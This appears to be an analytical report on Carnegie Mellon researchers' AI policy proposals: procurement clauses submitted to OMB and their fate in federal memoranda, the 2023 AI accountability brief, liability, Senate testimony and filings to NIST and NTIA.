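The comment proposed two standard contract clauses for software that a city already has. The first would require vendors to tell the agency when they add AI features to an existing product, and the agency's chief AI officer would then review the product immediately. The second, for use where appropriate, would let the agency switch off features such as an AI assistant in an email program for the whole organisation, and sometimes for single users. The vendor would have to guarantee that the original product still worked. Agencies would add both clauses to existing contracts at renewal.

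The researchers argued that vendors could send the same notices to their city and state customers at little extra cost. The interviews suggest that cities would benefit, since six of the 19 employees in the finished study had struggled to disable AI features embedded in software they needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a city can't easily give up its document system.

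The team supported the second clause by citing a passage of M-24-10 on opting out, which was for individuals who preferred a human decision. The passage gave agencies no right to disable part of a product, so the clause was new, and more demanding than the comment implied. A vendor might have to maintain an old version alongside the new one for years.

Notices also take time to review. If an agency had 1,000 applications and each gained two AI features a year, the chief AI officer would have to review about eight features every working day. A clause that covers every feature needs a way to distinguish a spelling suggestion from a tool that summarises medical files.

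### Price and small purchases

Under "lowest price technically acceptable" selection, an agency sets a minimum technical standard and buys the cheapest product that meets it. Suppose two translation tools meet the standard, one at $100,000 and the other at $105,000, and only the more expensive one comes with error rates for each dialect. The agency has to buy the cheaper one. The comment urged OMB to limit this method for AI.

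It also left open whether fairness and privacy should be minimum requirements for every product or earn a bidder extra credit. If the agency had made dialect results part of the minimum, the cheaper tool would have failed and the method would have done no harm. But a minimum gives vendors no reason to exceed it, so extra credit is better where quality varies and buyers can measure it. The comment added that an agency should do without AI if it can't afford a system that is unbiased and protects privacy. This is too simple, because the employees who would do the work instead may also be biased, so Ghani's comparison with human decisions is a better test.

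The last gap was AI that cities acquired outside formal procurement. Cities exempt purchases below a set price from full review. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, but a procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these thresholds use it to sort projects by risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. Cities also acquired AI through gifts, research partnerships and "piggyback" contracts, in which one government adopts another's existing agreement.

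The comment asked OMB to consider how its standards could apply to these routes but did not propose a method. One city's central review covered anything involving a company, including gifts, and three cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free tools. Fully reviewing every tool would slow down harmless experiments, so the depth of the review should depend on how the agency uses the tool.

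### What OMB adopted

OMB issued its contract rules, M-24-18, on 24 September 2024, the last day of its 180-day deadline. In April 2025 the new administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, as JD Supra noted, and M-24-18 with M-25-22. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption of AI. A July 2026 White House list of OMB memoranda included both replacements and no successor to either.

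In these documents, "must" creates a duty and "should" gives advice. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) included much of what the comment had proposed, often as advice. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) kept some of those proposals.

| The comment's advice | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
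|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a service contractor uses AI | Adopted, as advice | Partly adopted: agencies decide when to require disclosure |
| Assess impact before and after choosing a vendor | Partly adopted: planners consider effects on rights and safety | Adopted in a simpler form: agencies list risks first and recheck before selection |
| Test on data that match the real use | Adopted for AI that affects rights or safety | Adopted for AI contracts generally |
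| Run a short trial before a long contract | Adopted, as advice | Partly adopted: agencies must test proposals where practicable |
| Build benchmarks for public services | Absent, apart from NIST's existing face recognition tests | Absent |
| Require notice of new AI features | Adopted, as advice | Partly adopted: agencies "should consider" it |
| Let agencies opt out of new features | Partly adopted: agencies review a feature before accepting it | Partly adopted: contracts may require a return to an earlier version |
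| Limit lowest-price selection | Adopted, as advice | Dropped |
| Cover free tools and small purchases | Absent | Absent |

The news site MeriTalk judged that the 2025 memoranda largely pursue the same goals as the old ones. That is fair for testing, but less so for notice and price. On testing, Vought went further than Young by requiring agencies to try out proposed systems before the award, as far as practicable. M-25-21 partly makes up for the missing rule on free tools, because it governs how agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the memo's minimum requirements. This should include a free chatbot if its answers are the main basis for a decision about someone's benefits.

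Both procurement memoranda weaken the advice they adopted by exempting some AI. They exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, although the surprises that cities described came from this kind of software. They also exclude AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, an exemption that could cover the company that graded the streets.

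In M-24-18, OMB nevertheless told officials to ask about such use, and a footnote gave the example of a vendor that recommends which roads to repair and uses AI to forecast traffic in each neighbourhood. The example is close to the street-rating case and is the best sign that someone at OMB had read the comment. But it concerns traffic forecasts, not grades for road quality, and neither memorandum cites the comment. Other people may have suggested the same safeguards, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the comment influenced OMB.

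### Newer clauses and the vendors' objections

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, adds further rules for language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their contract policies and requires them to let users report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must supply training details and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. This is more documentation than many cities could obtain, but the comment's warning about general benchmarks applies to those scores. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists an exemption for models under free, open-source licences.

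GSA has gone further in requiring notice of changes. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and officials may add it to existing contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government of any change that makes a system's output materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. Vendors don't have to report harmless new features. This avoids the flood of reviews but lets vendors judge what is harmless. The government may also suspend a language model at any time, although the rest of the product may not keep working without it.

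The clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain AI, so it applies to software that OMB's memoranda may exempt. It doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The street-grading company would probably have had nothing to report.

Vendors objected to parts of GSA's drafts in a separate consultation two years after OMB's. The critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, and one of their complaints was the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and among subcontractors, its requirements now apply only to those that handle government data.

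Andrews's principle makes sense for privacy, since a developer that never receives an agency's files can't leak them. It works less well for performance. The developer of a translation model may never see a city's data, yet its choice of training data determines whether the model can translate the residents' dialect. Under GSA's clause, the main contractor remains responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it may get no better answers from a developer than the cities did.

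## Holding developers and agencies to account

Contract clauses bind only companies that sell to the government. The initiative's first policy brief, *Toward AI Accountability* (2023), called for federal rules that would reach AI developers and users across the economy. Its 14 co-authors included Ghani, Heidari, Forlizzi and Krishnan. The brief came out in January, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Its definition of AI, taken from a NIST draft, mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not generated text or images.

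### Why companies cannot do it alone

The co-authors expected companies to keep developing norms and good practice, but objected to relying on that alone because self-regulation tends to deal with harms after they have happened. They thought existing law had the same fault. It covers one field at a time and looks at outcomes, so it gives businesses little guidance on how to build a system properly. They wrote that some organisations had exploited this ambiguity, but named none.

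They also argued that countries with dependable checks on AI would gain a competitive advantage because people would trust their systems. This is plausible for cautious buyers such as hospitals, but the brief contains no evidence for it. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took the opposite view when she criticised a later federal report on AI accountability. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she said that policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. That may be true, but the companies that cut corners are also the least likely to adopt such frameworks.

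Even with good rules, it can be hard to work out who caused a failure. The co-authors called this the "many hands" problem. A bad result may come from how an agency bought the system, the data someone selected, the statistical model or how staff fitted the software into their work. Often several of these contribute.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to read application forms, a model to judge who qualifies, and a caseworker to act on the result. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). About one applicant in seven is affected by an error, yet each supplier can show that its own part met a 95% target. The co-authors therefore wanted regulators to judge the whole system. That would reveal the failure, but the brief doesn't settle who should answer for it.

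Krishnan and a co-author, Carol Smith, had already offered NIST a partial answer in *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021), which suggested measuring accountability by whether an organisation has a written governance structure that assigns it by role. In the benefits office, one named official would answer for the final decisions, regardless of the suppliers' scores. An auditor can easily check such a document, but an organisation can also write one and ignore it.

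### The recommendations

The brief has four groups of recommendations:

1. **Participation.** Involve a wider range of people, including those a system affects, in choosing its objective, developing it and evaluating it.
2. **Process and product.** Examine how developers built a system as well as how it performs, and require an impact assessment before deployment.
3. **Standards and incentives.** Define measures of reliability, require audits above a set level of risk, publish ratings of companies' compliance, and limit liability.
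4. **Expertise.** Give agencies the money, tools and staff to enforce the rules.

The brief's heading on participation begins with "Require", but the detailed proposals are only for the government to support research on methods, and they would create no rule that companies must follow.

The case for checking both process and product is stronger. The vendor of the Vietnamese translation tool had tested it, and it still failed the city's residents. A product can also pass a test because its developer tuned it to that test. The co-authors thought separate evaluations would be best.

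To support compulsory impact assessments, they wrote that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires them before anyone adopts AI. This overstates the law. Article 35 requires an assessment only before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and it mentions "new technologies" but not AI. An employer whose software automatically rejects job applicants would need an assessment, but the company that graded a city's streets with AI probably would not, because the condition of a road is not personal data. The duty also falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is often the buyer rather than the developer.

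The GDPR is therefore a precedent for assessing risky uses of personal data, but the co-authors asked for much more. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, comes closer because it requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

The co-authors wanted audits to stay confidential to protect trade secrets, but wanted the ratings to be public. The brief links to a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that offers some support for publicity. An earlier audit had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ for software that often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. When the researchers tested new versions, all three companies had improved, with error rates for these women of between about 2% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%.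 Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the difference, and the three may have fixed only the fault the first audit had exposed.

To give agencies more expertise, the co-authors suggested that researchers who accept federal grants in this field should spend some time working with an agency. This is sensible because the government can't match private salaries, though it would also bring more grants to universities. They also recommended hiring through programs such as the U.S. Digital Service, which President Donald Trump turned into the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025 as part of his effort to cut the cost of government.

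### Who pays for the harm

Carnegie Mellon University's liability proposal is the weakest part of the brief. It recommended limiting liability to harms that result from a system's intended use "as defined by the AI developer". The limit has some merit, because no developer can foresee everything and a buyer who ignores a clear warning deserves some of the blame. It would also give developers a reason to state what their products are for.

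But a developer could write a narrow definition and escape responsibility for harm it expects. Suppose a chatbot's terms exclude medical advice, although its developer knows that many people ask it about their symptoms. A safeguard would cost $1 million and prevent $10 million of harm. If the developer isn't liable for the excluded use, it saves $1 million by leaving the safeguard out, and patients bear the $10 million of harm.

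A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966, when it ruled that General Motors had no duty to make its cars safer in a crash because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable even if nobody intends them, and this view prevailed. In most states, manufacturers may now be liable for harm from reasonably foreseeable uses of a product, including some kinds of misuse. Courts may not treat every AI system as a product, but where they do, the brief's limit would protect AI developers more than the law protects carmakers.

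In its memorandum for the administration that took office in January 2025, the Block Center proposed assigning liability according to how much control the developer, the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and the end user each had. If a hospital used a chatbot, for example, the developer would be liable for leaving out a safeguard it could have added, and the hospital would be liable for switching that safeguard off. The chapter on healthcare adds that hospitals hesitate to adopt AI when it is unclear whether the clinician or the developer would be held responsible for a mistake.

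However, control can be difficult to establish. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download controlled its training and the decision to publish it, but can't control how people use it afterward. The memorandum has no rule for dividing responsibility in such a case.

### Krishnan's four requests to the Senate

Between the two documents, on 12 September 2023, Krishnan testified to the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security. Carnegie Mellon University listed his four recommendations, which had mixed fortunes:

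1. **Require every federal agency to use the NIST framework**, from design and procurement to daily use. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill to do this in November 2023, but it lapsed with that Congress. OMB wrote its own list of required practices for risky uses instead.
2. **Require all models that produce content to label it**, and require a tool that detects the label. The White House relied on voluntary promises, and eight more companies signed up on the day Krishnan testified. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool.
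3. **Require standard documentation that a trusted third party can verify**, like an audited financial statement. Federal agencies now have to obtain some documentation from vendors of language models, but this is a condition of purchase, not a general duty to submit to an audit.
4. **Fund an AI Lead Response Team (ALRT)** to record incidents and vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes. The university's Software Engineering Institute set up a narrower team for AI security in November 2023. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal incident response to cover AI and for a new centre to share information about AI security threats.

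Krishnan wanted the labelling proposal to cover open-source models, but people who run such a model on their own computers can often remove the code that adds the label. Labels would still help identify content from the large commercial services, which most people use to make it.

Krishnan modelled the response team on the computer emergency response team the government established at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. That team collects reports of security flaws, works with vendors on repairs and warns users. This approach suits a flaw that lets an attacker steal data through a chatbot better than it suits unfair decisions, because a single rejected loan doesn't look like an incident, and the pattern may appear only when someone compares thousands of cases. Retraining a model can also create new errors, whereas a software patch usually has a narrower effect. Carnegie Mellon was an obvious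 place to put such a team, so Krishnan was also recommending work his university could expect to win.

### The memorandum for the next administration

The memorandum lists eight faculty members and five staff and other contributors. Only Krishnan and Sarah Fox, who studies technology and work, had also written the 2023 brief. The memorandum's chapter "Safe and Responsible AI" keeps the brief's main point, that high-risk systems need mandatory checks, but changes much of the rest.

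| Subject | 2023 brief | Transition memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Impact assessments before deployment, and compulsory audits above a risk threshold | Compulsory evaluation for high-risk uses such as healthcare and law enforcement, with checks elsewhere depending on risk |
| Transparency | Public ratings of compliance, with audit data protected | Different levels of explanation for users, regulators and auditors, plus logs that auditors can inspect |
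| Liability | Only for the use the developer intended | According to control |
| Participation | Affected people help to choose goals and evaluate results | No equivalent in the safety chapter, which asks for outside ethical oversight of high-risk uses |
| Public bodies | More experts for the Federal Trade Commission, NIST and others | NIST, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and others rate AI models |

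Tiered transparency is an improvement because one document could hardly serve both the people affected by a decision and the auditors reviewing it. A person whose benefits have stopped needs to know why they stopped and how to appeal, while an auditor needs test data and decision logs.

The plan for ratings is less convincing. NIST writes standards and has no general power to make companies submit their models, though the Block Center described it as a regulatory agency. Congress would have to give NIST new powers or assign the ratings to a regulator. A single fairness rating would also hide the choices that Ghani wanted agencies to make openly, such as which errors matter most.

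The safety chapter opens by citing two "rigorous studies" of AI's effect on productivity. In one, an experiment published in *Science*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals finished writing tasks faster and better with ChatGPT. In the other, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the Toner-Rodgers paper's data or in the truth of its research.

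The Block Center could not have known this in advance, but the paper was a recent draft that no journal had published, so calling it "rigorous" was generous. None of the safety recommendations depends on the paper. The error matters more to the chapter on science, which cites it for the idea that AI could dramatically speed up research.

### Federal policy since January 2025

The new administration agreed with the Block Center on supporting research into AI testing, but not on regulating private companies. On his first day, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The AI Action Plan backed guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, as well as research on measuring AI systems. The 2025 OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI requires testing and impact assessments for high-impact systems. This is close to what both Carnegie Mellon documents recommended, but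 it applies only to federal agencies, not to private hospitals or employers.

The memorandum recommended a stronger Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that could assess AI models. But in July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw for its budget by almost half.

The administration also wanted NIST to revise its framework. NIST had published the first full version in January 2023, the month of the initiative's brief, and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In the first version, NIST asks organisations to give priority to workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, so the revision would change some of the advice as well as the wording.

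This shows a drawback of Krishnan's first recommendation. While the framework is voluntary, an agency that preferred the old text can keep using its ideas. If the law made the framework compulsory, whoever controlled NIST could change every agency's duties by editing one document.

### What went to NTIA and NIST

In April 2023 NTIA opened a consultation on the subject of the initiative's brief, asking how companies could give outsiders reliable evidence that their AI systems are legal, effective and safe (NTIA, 2023). Comments were due by 12 June. No comment from the initiative has been found. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, counted more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and about 15% of those, or roughly 26, came from academic or other research bodies. Her introduction cites many commenters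 but none from Carnegie Mellon, which is only weak evidence that the initiative did not comment, since the report could not cite everyone.

The resulting report, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), nevertheless has much in common with the brief. It recommended mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, more expert federal staff and further work on liability. It also proposed AI "nutrition labels", a comparison Krishnan had used for model documentation in his testimony. But the idea was already familiar, and without a documented filing there is no good reason to credit Carnegie Mellon.

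Goodman described accountability as a chain in which information makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation leads to consequences such as lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Krishnan's documentation proposal therefore could not work alone. If no buyer, regulator or court acts on a label that shows a high error rate, the developer has no reason to change anything.

In December 2023, as Biden's order had directed, NIST asked for advice on evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI, with a deadline of 2 February 2024 (NIST, 2023). NIST's list of responses has no entry for Carnegie Mellon, the Block Center or the initiative. The list names many individuals without their employers, so someone from the university may have responded as an individual.

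The documented Carnegie Mellon filings to NIST came from the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-funded research centre at the university. The institute sent the 2021 comment by Krishnan, Smith and three colleagues months before the initiative launched. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists the institute again.

In the 2021 comment, Dzombak and colleagues told NIST to begin by asking what problem a system solves, for whom, and whether AI is the right solution. Ghani gave the Senate similar advice two years later. They warned that reducing one risk can create another, and that an AI system changes as people use it. They also wanted NIST to ask whether an organisation was capable of building a trustworthy system. A hospital with no one able to monitor a model shouldn't rely on it, even if the model did well in the vendor's tests. Dzombak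 and colleagues described AI risk management as still in "the artisan phase", which suggests that precise audit rules would be hard to write soon.

### The centre that NIST funds

Carnegie Mellon's largest documented role with NIST in this field is as a research partner. In September 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million for a joint centre to test and evaluate modern AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center* named Krishnan as lead research coordinator and listed Ghani and Heidari among the experts guiding the work. The centre aimed to improve the science of measuring AI risks, check evaluation methods with companies and public bodies, and turn the results into practical tools.

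The work is relevant to nearly everything the brief and the memorandum proposed, because auditors can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to measure. But the university has a financial interest in the advice. After the award, the Block Center urged the new administration to fund a "new science base" for evaluating AI through NIST and four other federal bodies. Krishnan, a leader of the NIST centre, contributed to that memorandum. It describes the university's expertise but does not mention the $6 million.
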